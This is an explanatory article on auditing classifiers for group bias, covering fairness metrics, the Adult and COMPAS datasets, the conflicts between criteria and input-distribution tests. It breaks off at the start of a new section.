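# Auditing classifiers for group bias with output metrics, input tests and canonical inputs

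## What a group fairness audit measures

A group fairness audit examines whether an automated decision system disadvantages people of a particular sex, race, age or other social group. Banks use such systems to pick out loan applicants who seem likely to repay, employers use them to choose candidates for interview, and some American courts use them to rate defendants by their risk of reoffending. The auditor may be a regulator, a journalist, an academic or a member of the company's own staff. Most audits compare the decisions that each group receives. Others examine the data behind the decisions or the workings of the software, and the different methods do not always find the same bias.

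The software is usually a binary classifier, a program that assigns each person one of two outcomes. It uses a person's features $X$, such as income, years in work and past defaults, to compute a score $R = f(X)$ that rises with the estimated chance of repayment. Everyone whose score reaches a fixed threshold $t$ gets the loan, so the decision $\hat{Y}$ is 1 (approve) when $R \ge t$ and 0 (refuse) otherwise. The true label $Y$, which the lender wants to know, is 1 if the applicant is creditworthy and 0 if not. Moving the threshold changes who gets a loan even though the scores stay the same, so an audit of decisions covers only one threshold.

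A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups an auditor compares. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that deleting it from the features is an ineffective safeguard, because other features allow a good guess at it. Such features are called proxies. They can be as subtle as a postcode or as obvious as a household relationship column with values such as "Husband" and "Wife", which appears in one of the census datasets that fairness researchers use most.

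Discrimination law in many countries distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of group membership, as when a bank subtracts points from women's scores. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a group without justification. For example, a bank that refuses all part-time workers may turn away far more women than men, in which case it needs a good reason for the rule. Either kind of discrimination can produce a gap in approval rates, and the legal tests involve more than the size of the gap.

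### One lender, five metrics

An output metric is a fairness measure that an auditor computes from decisions or scores, with or without the true labels. The common metrics are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same hypothetical lender, which receives 100 applications from each of two groups.

| | Creditworthy, approved | Creditworthy, refused | Not creditworthy, approved | Not creditworthy, refused |
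|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Group B | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

The base rate, the share of people whose true label is favourable, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity or independence, holds when the decision is statistically independent of the protected attribute. With $G$ for group membership, the condition is

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b).$$

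Demographic parity requires groups to have equal positivity rates, where a group's positivity rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. A lender that approves 50% of group A and 32% of group B misses parity by 18 percentage points. Some auditors use the ratio of the two rates instead of the difference. Hardt and colleagues describe a version, linked to the "80% rule" of the legal literature, in which a classifier fails if one group's rate is four fifths of the other's or lower. The lender's ratio is 0.64, so it fails this test.

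Equal opportunity compares only the people who deserved approval. It requires equal true positive rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=b).$$

The lender approves 40 of 50 creditworthy applicants in group A and 16 of 20 in group B. The true positive rate is 0.8 in both groups, so the lender satisfies equal opportunity. Equalised odds (or separation) also requires equal false positive rates. The lender approves 10 of 50 applicants who are not creditworthy in group A and 16 of 80 in group B, a rate of 0.2 in both, so it is fair by this standard too. Hardt and colleagues proposed both criteria partly because a perfect classifier always satisfies them. A perfect classifier would approve 50 of the 100 applicants in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B, which would violate demographic parity by 30 percentage points.

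Predictive parity turns the conditional probability around. It starts from the people the lender approved and requires that equal shares of them be creditworthy:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=b).$$

This share is the precision, or positive predictive value. It is 40 out of 50 in group A, or 0.8, and 16 out of 32 in group B, or 0.5. The classifier errs at the same rates in both groups, but its precision differs because the base rates differ. With a 20% error rate among uncreditworthy applicants, it approves 10 of the 50 in group A and 16 of the 80 in group B. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, treat predictive parity as a relaxation of a wider criterion, sufficiency, which also requires refusals to be equally reliable across groups. The classifier fails that requirement too, since 80% of its refusals are correct in group A and 94% in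 group B.

Calibration applies to the score and not the decision. A score is calibrated within groups if, for every value $r$,

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid R=r, G=b) = r.$$

If a score is calibrated within each group, 80% of people with a score of 0.8 should turn out creditworthy, whichever group they belong to. Suppose the lender gave everyone it approved a score of 0.8 and everyone it refused 0.2. Those scores would be exactly right for group A, but in group B the true shares are 0.5 and about 0.06, so the scores would overstate that group's creditworthiness at both levels. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) describes equality of predictive values as a weaker version of calibration. With only two scores, as in this example, both conditions depend on the same four shares, one for each score in each group.

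So the same decisions pass two of the metrics and fail the others. These metrics generally conflict when groups have different base rates.

The metrics also differ in the data they require. Demographic parity needs only decisions and group membership. The other metrics also need true labels, which Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, call a strong assumption. For example, the bank eventually learns which approved applicants repaid, so it can compute precision, but it never learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Its records therefore don't show that the four people it turned away in group B were creditworthy, and without that information nobody can calculate the true positive rate.

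### The Adult and COMPAS datasets

Researchers test audit methods mostly on public data, and they use little of what is available. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness and found more than 200 datasets. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81, and German Credit, the third most popular, in 35. Many of those 35 articles compare men with women, even though a coding flaw in the dataset makes it impossible to recover the applicants' sex.

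The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* dataset (1996) contains 48,842 records with 14 features, including age, education, occupation, race and sex. The records come from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey and cover working people over 16. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The people in the dataset were not applying for anything, so the "favourable decision" in an Adult experiment is only a prediction of high income.

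The $50,000 threshold is a bigger problem than the data's age. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Retiring Adult* that in 1994 about 24% of Americans earned more than $50,000, but only 12% of Black Americans and 11% of women did. A classifier can therefore be accurate for both groups by predicting a low income for nearly everyone. A standard logistic regression was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, whereas models are often less accurate for historically disadvantaged groups. Ding and colleagues then rebuilt the dataset with actual incomes and varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000. The violations of demographic parity and equal opportunity changed substantially with the threshold, and enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. As a replacement, they released folktables, a set of prediction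 tasks from the much larger American Community Survey. Its income task has 1.66 million records for 2018 alone, and the fairness results differ greatly from state to state.

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that Northpointe, now Equivant, sold to American courts. Journalists at ProPublica compiled the COMPAS dataset to audit the score. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they used a public records request to obtain the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. They kept the 11,757 people whom the county had assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 and above as higher risk. It defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years.

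Here the "positive" prediction is the unfavourable one, so a false positive is a person wrongly marked as dangerous. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants were false positives. But among defendants marked as higher-risk, police arrested similar shares again, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants. Northpointe defended its product with different metrics from those ProPublica had emphasised. The invented lender has the opposite pattern, with equal error rates but unequal precision.

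The arrest records are the weak point, because an arrest depends on where police patrol and whom they stop, as well as on what people do. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes similar problems in the rest of the data: past arrests serve as features, officers record race inconsistently, and no one can observe whether a detained person would have been arrested if released. If these errors vary by race, a classifier's true positive rates may be equal across races in the data but unequal in reality. Fabris and colleagues conclude that we should be sceptical of claims that such experiments have real-world significance.

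The file that most researchers download also contains a clear mistake. ProPublica dropped people it could not follow for two years, but kept them if they had already been arrested again. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, counted 998 people who were wrongly included. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values. The false positive rates stay the same because they depend only on people who were not arrested again, so ProPublica's best-known finding still holds.

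Most later studies use the COMPAS file to train their own classifiers, whose results depend partly on chance. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models trained on this data had radically different error rates by group. Combining the models' predictions by vote shrank the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8% and 3%, well below what much of the literature reports. An audit method that finds bias in a single COMPAS model may therefore have detected a chance result of one training run.

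### What an auditor can obtain

ProPublica had defendants' COMPAS scores, outcomes and race, which are enough to compute every metric defined above, but it never saw the model. An auditor with more cooperation, or a court order, may get access to the model itself.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines the usual terms for the kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor designs inputs, submits them and studies the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input) and its gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in any input. Grey-box access lies between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, source code and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability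 and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data, so an auditor with access to the entire model may still not know whose records it was trained on.

*A Survey of Identification and Mitigation of Machine Learning Algorithmic Biases* (Risser, Picard and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cases in which the auditor observes the protected attribute, can estimate it from other data, or has no record of it. In the last case, the auditor cannot compute even demographic parity, regardless of how much access they have to the model.

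Access to a classifier's internals helps only a little in estimating output metrics. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, built 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and trained neural networks to estimate each one's demographic parity gap. Giving those networks more queries, up to 100, cut their average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the networks were reasonably large. Giving them the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs. Internal access helped a great deal when the developer could secretly return the answer to a different input, a setting in which a detector given only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance.

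Access to scores can still reduce the number of queries an audit needs. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, simulated an auditor who queries one person at a time and stops once the evidence shows whether a gap exceeds 5 percentage points. For an Adult classifier with a 17-point gap in positivity rates, the auditor needed an average of 191 queries using decisions alone and 77 using logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. On American Community Survey data, where the gap was 9 points, the averages were 2,349 and 708. The logit audit tests the gap in average scores as a proxy for the gap in decisions. Equal opportunity was harder to audit because only people with the favourable true label count. For the same Adult classifier, the equal opportunity gap was 7.5 points, and 16 of 20 decision-only audits ended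 without a verdict.

An audit's result can depend heavily on which people the auditor queries. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californians and audited it with residents of other American states. The true demographic parity gap was 0.01. The auditor's estimate was off by about 0.13 on average, and for six states the auditor would have reached the wrong conclusion about the model.

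### The kinds of evidence

Output metrics describe what happened to the lender's 200 applicants. Other audits gather evidence of a different sort about the same lender. An input-distribution test checks whether the features of the two groups differ, before any model has touched them. Canonical inputs are artificial applicants that an auditor generates so that the model rates them very highly; if nearly all of them turn out to be men, that is a clue to what the model prefers. An explanation audit breaks each score into the contributions of income, job history and so on, and compares those contributions across groups. A counterfactual pair tests whether an application fares differently after a change of sex, and perhaps of whatever the auditor thinks follows from sex. Finally, an auditor can search the model's activations for a trace of group membership. The requirements differ a good deal:

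| Evidence | Access to the model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Output metrics | Decisions; scores for calibration | Protected attribute; true labels for all but demographic parity |
| Input-distribution tests | None | Features and protected attribute |
| Canonical inputs by gradient descent | Gradients | List of features and their possible values |
| Canonical inputs from a generative model | Outputs for many inputs | Realistic records on which to train the generator |
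| Explanation distributions | Queries, or weights for faster methods | Features and protected attribute |
| Counterfactual pairs | Queries | Features; for some methods, a causal account of group membership |
| Internal analysis | Weights and activations | Examples with known group membership |

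## What output metrics can and cannot establish

The lender in the worked example has the same error rates in both groups, but its approvals are correct less often in group B. Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that when base rates differ, a classifier that makes both correct and mistaken approvals cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision across groups.

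### Why the metrics conflict

Take a group of $n$ people with base rate $p$. A classifier with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR makes $np\cdot\mathrm{TPR}$ correct approvals and $n(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$ mistaken ones. If its precision is PPV (positive predictive value), it makes $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ mistaken approvals for every correct one. Therefore

$$\frac{n(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}{np\,\mathrm{TPR}}=\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}},$$

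which rearranges to

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}.$$

For the lender's group A, the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. For group B, it is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8, also 0.2. Both match the false positive rates in the table. Suppose the lender also wants a precision of 0.8 in group B while still approving 16 of the 20 creditworthy applicants there. The false positive rate in group B must fall to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The lender could then approve only 4 of the 80 uncreditworthy applicants in group B, while it approves 10 of the 50 in group A.

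Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score of creditworthy people is the same in each group, and so is the average score of uncreditworthy people. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, meaning that the features reveal with certainty who will repay.

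The proof is short. Let $x$ be the average score of uncreditworthy people and $y$ the average score of creditworthy people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=p.$$

The other two conditions require the same $x$ and $y$ in both groups. Each base rate defines a line, and two lines with different base rates cross only at $x=0$, $y=1$, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and there are many solutions, including the useless one of giving everyone the same score. Even meeting all three conditions approximately requires almost equal base rates or almost perfect prediction.

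The lender example illustrates the trade-off. Calibrating the scores for group B means lowering 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.2 to about 0.06. The average score for creditworthy people is then 0.41 in group B and 0.68 in group A.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. A group with base rate $p$ has a positivity rate of $p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their positivity rates match only when TPR equals FPR, which means that creditworthy applicants are no more likely to be approved than others. These constraints hold however the lender makes its decisions, so they also apply to a human loan officer.

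### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they had chosen metrics that conflict. Besides the gap in false positives, ProPublica found that 48% of white defendants who were arrested again had received a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both races.

In ProPublica's data, police rearrested 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants within two years. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and met predictive parity at the cutoff ProPublica used and at higher ones. Error rates differed between the two groups at these cutoffs, including the stricter one that some critics preferred.

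Her formula also shows roughly how much the base rates contribute. The factor $p/(1-p)$ is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If precision and true positive rates were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would still be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. The difference comes from a higher true positive rate among black defendants (72% against 52%), partly offset by slightly higher precision.

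The formula accounts for much of the gap in false positive rates, but it doesn't make the gap inevitable. COMPAS could have had equal precision and equal false positive rates if it had flagged a much smaller share of the black defendants who were later arrested. The base rates are also open to question because they depend on arrest records and on the file that Barenstein corrected.

Even a gap with a statistical explanation can harm people. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives low-risk defendants the minimum penalty and high-risk defendants the maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the races is then the maximum penalty minus the minimum, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high score added a year to a sentence, the COMPAS figures would imply that black defendants who were never arrested again received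 sentences averaging 2.6 months longer than those of white defendants who were never arrested again.

### Equal thresholds and unequal error rates

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make the more radical criticism that error rates are the wrong thing to equalise. They argue that a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody, based on the costs and benefits of the decision. For example, if preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, a court should detain people whose risk is 50% or more. Any rule without a single threshold would release some people who are riskier than others it detains.

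This policy generally produces unequal error rates. Suppose a second lender uses only three scores, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. In both groups, each score equals the probability that an applicant with that score is creditworthy, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5.

| | Applicants scoring 0.9 / 0.6 / 0.1 | Positivity rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
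| Group A | 40 / 20 / 40 | 60% | 92% | 25% | 80% |
| Group B | 10 / 20 / 70 | 30% | 75% | 12.5% | 70% |

The lender holds everyone to the same standard and its scores are correct, but it fails demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity because scores are distributed differently in each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A lender that discriminates by setting different cutoffs for different groups treats people near the cutoff differently, but error rates and precision are averages that also include people far from it.

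The same problem affects audits of human decisions. The usual test, called an outcome test, compares how often decisions about each group succeed, much as predictive parity does. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) develops an alternative that estimates each group's threshold and risk distribution together. The paper studies 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and finds that the outcome test can mislead in practice.

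Forcing error rates to match also has drawbacks. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending for the Broward County defendants and assumed that the right threshold for detention was 25%. The best rule with equal false positive rates needed thresholds of 17% and 31%. The paper's argument only works if the 17% threshold applies to white defendants, whom it describes as facing an overly strict standard, although one sentence assigns that threshold to black defendants. Such a rule would detain some low-risk white defendants and release some high-risk black defendants, whose communities would bear most of the resulting crime.

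Making the predictions worse can also close the gap in false positive rates. The researchers blurred the scores of black defendants by giving people with different risks the same average score. The rates became equal once those scores were barely better than chance. Their AUC (the probability that a random reoffender scores higher than a random non-reoffender) had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57.

The threshold argument is convincing if the risk estimates are accurate and mistakes are equally harmful for everyone. But Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that biased arrest records can inflate the estimated risk of black defendants, and that detention may do more social harm in some communities than in others. An auditor who sees unequal error rates can't tell whether the lender used different thresholds without also knowing how risk varies within each group. A single threshold doesn't prove fairness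 either, because the scores themselves may be biased.

### Discriminating while passing

A classifier can meet demographic parity and still treat one group badly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2011) describes a decision-maker who deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that their later failures seem to justify excluding the group. The first lender could do this by keeping its decisions for group A and approving 50 uncreditworthy applicants in group B and none of the 20 creditworthy ones. Both groups would then have a positivity rate of 50%.

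This can also happen without malice. Hardt and colleagues point out that a classifier with little training data on one group may select the right number of its members but choose them badly. Either case would violate equal opportunity, since no creditworthy applicant in group B gets a loan.

A classifier can satisfy predictive parity even when its positivity rates differ between groups by almost 100 percentage points. Yeom and Tschantz (2018) proved this in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* for a strict version of the metric, which requires both approvals and refusals to be equally reliable across groups.

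Their construction bases the decision almost entirely on group membership. Say a lender has many thousands of applicants, with the same base rates of 50% in group A and 20% in group B, and approves 99% of group A and 1% of group B. It can choose whom to approve so that 50.3% of approved applicants and 19.7% of refused applicants are creditworthy in each group. This satisfies the test exactly, yet almost every uncreditworthy person in group A gets a loan and about 97% of creditworthy people in group B are refused.

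Calibration has a similar weakness. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If black and white applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated. The bank can then refuse nearly all black applicants by refusing neighbourhoods with high default rates, even though many people there would repay. American banks once did something close to this, an illegal practice known as redlining.

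Equalised odds is harder to cheat, provided that the labels are accurate. Yeom and Tschantz call it disparity amplification when a classifier's decisions differ more between groups than the quality it is supposed to predict. They show that equalised odds prevents this by keeping the gap in positivity rates no larger than the gap in base rates. The first lender's positivity rates differ by 18 points and its base rates by 30.

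Whether the lender amplifies a disparity depends on whether its labels are right. If the groups really differ by 30 points in creditworthiness, an 18-point gap in approvals amplifies nothing. If they are equally creditworthy and the recorded difference comes from past discrimination, all 18 points are amplification. Yeom and Tschantz connect the first assumption with equalised odds and the second with demographic parity. If the 30-point difference is real, a classifier that meets demographic parity can be right at most 85% of the time, averaged over the two groups.

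### Two lenders that no metric can separate

Hardt and colleagues identified a limit that applies to every output metric. They call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the joint distribution of the label, the group, and the score or decision. Demographic parity, equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration are all oblivious. They constructed two situations that call for different intuitive verdicts but have the same joint distribution, so no oblivious test can distinguish them.

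In the first situation, a lender knows each applicant's home language and financial activity. Home language reveals the applicant's group, which is correlated with repayment. Financial activity is related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score combines the two, so people in one group get extra points for belonging to it. In the second, the groups differ in wealth, and repayment depends on wealth alone, so the most accurate score is wealth, without using group membership.

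To make the numbers match, let group membership $G$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Let the label $Y$ be $+1$ for people who repay and $-1$ for those who don't. In the first situation, 88% of group $+1$ and 12% of group $-1$ repay. Financial activity is $Y$ plus random noise from a standard bell curve, and the best score is $R=G+\text{financial activity}$. In group $+1$, scores cluster around 2 for the 88% who repay and around 0 for the rest.

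In the second situation, wealth in group $+1$ follows the same mixture, with 88% of people drawn from a bell curve centered at 2 and 12% from one centered at 0. Group $-1$ is the mirror image. A person with wealth $w$ repays with probability $1/(1+e^{-2w})$, the same probability as a person with score $w$ in the first situation. Any threshold therefore produces the same positivity rates, error rates and precision in both situations.

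An auditor with only these data must give both lenders the same verdict, although the first profiles people by group and the second does not. If both corrected their scores to meet equalised odds, the first would use financial activity alone, while the second would have to subtract points from people in the wealthier group because they belong to it. Neither passing nor failing the metric therefore establishes whether a lender profiles people by group.

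Access to the features alone doesn't solve the problem. Hardt and colleagues show that the same table of features can fit either account, so the auditor needs to know what the features mean or make assumptions about what causes what. An auditor who could edit the home language on an application and resubmit it would see the first lender's score change. That would be a different kind of test, because it requires running the model and not just examining its past decisions.

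### Objections and a defence

*LUCID* (Mazijn, Prunkl et al., 2022) proposes canonical inputs as a complement to output metrics and gives five objections to relying on the metrics alone. Each objection has merit, but some apply just as much to other kinds of audit.

People do disagree about what counts as a fair outcome. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes fairness as an "essentially contested" idea, meaning that people dispute what it means even when they understand each other. But canonical inputs don't avoid this problem, since somebody still has to decide which preferences in a model are unfair. Part of the disagreement is also factual, because people who trust the labels have reason to favour different metrics from people who don't.

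It is a theorem that no lender can satisfy every metric when base rates differ, but this limits designers more than auditors. An auditor can still calculate all the metrics and explain which ones matter for the decision at hand. Corbett-Davies and Goel go further and see such theorems mainly as conflicts between criteria that were already flawed.

Mazijn and colleagues also object that the metrics depend on a benchmark dataset, which may not resemble the people a model will judge. This is a serious problem for laboratory studies, as the errors in the COMPAS file and the misleading audits across American states show. It is less of a problem for audits of systems in use, such as ProPublica's, which used the scores and records of actual defendants. The paper overstates the objection when it says that statistical metrics require a ground truth, because demographic parity needs no labels. *Machine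 learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that this makes demographic parity useful when the labels are suspect. A hospital's records, for example, may measure spending instead of illness. The same survey warns that demographic parity is particularly easy to game.

Critics fairly complain that audits commonly check only a few prescribed groups. Parity between men and women doesn't guarantee parity between older men and older women. But positivity rates can be defined for groups other than those based on sex or race, and auditors can search through combinations of attributes if they have enough data. The experiments in *LUCID* have the same limitation, since they also examine a short list of recorded features.

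The last and most damaging objection is that outputs don't reveal the reasons for a decision, as the example of the two lenders with identical statistics shows. Equal approval rates can also hide two biased features whose effects cancel out. An auditor investigating direct discrimination needs evidence about how the model treats group membership, which no output metric can provide.

Many people affected by a classifier care about the outcome as well as the reason for it. A defendant who spends extra months in jail because of a false positive is worse off however the score was calculated. Output metrics measure how such burdens fall across groups. Calculating them takes only a table of counts, so an outsider can do it without the company's cooperation if the decisions are public. Hardt and colleagues note that oblivious tests are often the only ones available, because the model and its training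 data are secret.

Output metrics can also expose faults that are easy to interpret. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women who scored 7 on COMPAS reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. Assuming that the arrest records were comparable, COMPAS therefore overstated women's risk. An auditor can find this error with only scores, sex and later arrests. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women to avoid it.

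Output metrics most closely match the legal concept of indirect discrimination, which American law calls disparate impact. The Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion in 1955, which excluded many black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found the requirement unlawful, regardless of the company's motive, because it had little to do with job performance. If the diploma had been necessary for the work, the same disparity would have been legal. An auditor who finds a gap in positivity rates therefore still needs evidence about whether the classifier's criteria are relevant to the job or loan.

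## Testing whether the input data differ by group

Black employees at Duke Power were less likely than white employees to have finished high school. An auditor could have found that difference in the company's personnel records, without looking at a single promotion. An input-distribution test checks for such differences in all the features together. The condition is that the features $X$ are statistically independent of the protected attribute $G$:

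$$P(X \mid G=a)=P(X \mid G=b).$$

Comparing the features one at a time can miss differences between groups. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two yes-or-no features. In an everyday version, half of each group rents a home and half owns a car. In group A the renters are the people who own cars, while in group B they are the people who don't. Neither feature alone helps predict which group a person belongs to, but the two together determine it.

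### The classifier two-sample test

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. One way to run it is to train a second classifier, separate from the one under audit, to guess each person's group from the other features. If the features carry no information about group, the guesses should be no better than chance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure, which looks like this in a fairness audit:

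1. Label each record with the person's group, and remove the protected attribute from the features.
2. Shuffle the records and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict group.
4. Measure how well it predicts group in the test set.
5. Calculate how likely so good a result would be if the groups did not differ.

The last step is easy if the groups are the same size and the auditor measures accuracy. When the groups don't differ, guessing the groups of $n$ people is like tossing $n$ coins, so accuracy averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With 400 people in the test set, accuracy must be above about 54% to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a 64% chance of detecting the difference with 400 people and 94% with 1,000. But records in the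 test set can't also be used to train the classifier, and flexible classifiers, which find subtler patterns, need more training data. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes such tests as unsuitable for small datasets for this reason.

Accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger. If 89% of people are white, a classifier that always guesses "white" is right 89% of the time. Mougan and colleagues therefore use the AUC (area under the curve), applied here to group membership instead of reoffending. Let $g(x)$ be the estimated probability that a person with features $x$ belongs to group A, and draw one person at random from each group. Then

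$$\mathrm{AUC}=P\big(g(x_a)>g(x_b)\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}P\big(g(x_a)=g(x_b)\big).$$

An AUC of 1 means everyone in group A scores above everyone in group B. Always guessing "white" gives everyone the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. If the features are independent of group, every classifier has a true AUC of 0.5, and the auditor tests whether the measured value is higher. In simulations in the thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), the AUC test detected differences more often than the accuracy test, especially when one group made up only 20% of the data. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) instead suggests keeping accuracy but adjusting the cutoff at which the classifier switches its guess.

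An AUC clearly above 0.5 shows that the groups differ, but they can also differ when the AUC is 0.5 if the model used to predict group is too simple to detect the difference. For the renters and car owners, a logistic regression that only adds up the two weighted features has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the weights, while a decision tree could reach 1. In very large datasets, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so the size of the AUC matters as well as the p-value.

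### Kernel and Wasserstein distances

Other two-sample tests measure a distance between the groups directly. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two records, for example one that is near 1 when two incomes are within a few thousand dollars and near 0 when they are far apart. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within groups to similarity across them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=E[k(x_a,x_a')]+E[k(x_b,x_b')]-2E[k(x_a,x_b)].$$

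The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that records must move to turn one group's data into the other's. Another distance, Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, is the largest difference between the two populations in the share that any subgroup makes up.

These measures can give very different results. Suppose men and women have the same incomes, all in whole dollars, but a software fault adds one cent to every woman's record. A flexible enough classifier could identify everyone's sex and reach an AUC of 1, yet the Wasserstein distance is only one cent and the MMD is close to zero. Now suppose the records are correct, but 1% of the men each have an extra $1 million. The Wasserstein distance is $10,000, while the best possible AUC is about 0.505. The MMD is again small, because few people are affected and the kernel treats all very distant incomes as equally dissimilar.

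The AUC depends on how easy the groups are to tell apart, and the Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart they are. The MMD also depends on the kernel, which the auditor has to choose. Lopez-Paz and Oquab criticize kernel tests for returning values in units that are difficult to interpret. Kernel tests can still be as sensitive as the classifier test. On photographs of two kinds of facial expression, the classifier test detected the difference in 99.7% of trials and a full kernel test detected it in all of them, but a faster kernel test detected it in only 58%.

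### False alarms and misses

None of these tests involves the model under audit, so they can raise an alarm about a model that is fair. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, features $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent of group and $X_3$ is not. The quantity to predict is $Y=X_1+X_2$. A linear regression trained on enough data learns

$$f(X)=1\cdot X_1+1\cdot X_2+0\cdot X_3,$$

so its predictions are independent of group.

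If the groups are coded as $+1$ and $-1$ and $X_3$ is the group code plus standard normal noise, a classifier that predicts group from the three features can reach an AUC of 0.92, while one given only the model's predictions can't exceed 0.5. Mougan and colleagues found the same false alarm in a simulation that compared several kinds of test. The alarm is false only for this model, since the next model trained on the same records might use $X_3$.

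An input test can also miss discrimination, which is a more serious error. Suppose a lender computes a credit score that follows the same standard bell curve for men and women, subtracts one point from every woman's score, and approves everyone who ends up at zero or above. It approves 50% of men and 16% of women, which is direct discrimination. But the features other than sex are independent of sex, so an input test that leaves out sex has an AUC of 0.5 and detects no difference. Including sex in the test doesn't help, because the AUC is then 1 for every lender that records sex, whether or not the lender uses it.

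If the tested features are independent of group and the model uses only those features, its scores have the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity at every threshold. It may still fail equal opportunity. For example, suppose that each group has 100 applicants and a lender approves the 50 who have savings. In group A, 40 of the applicants with savings and 10 of those without are creditworthy. In group B, 25 of the applicants with savings and 25 of those without are creditworthy. The positivity rates are equal, but the true positive rate is 80% in group A and 50% in group B, because savings predict creditworthiness only in group A.

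### How far the data must move

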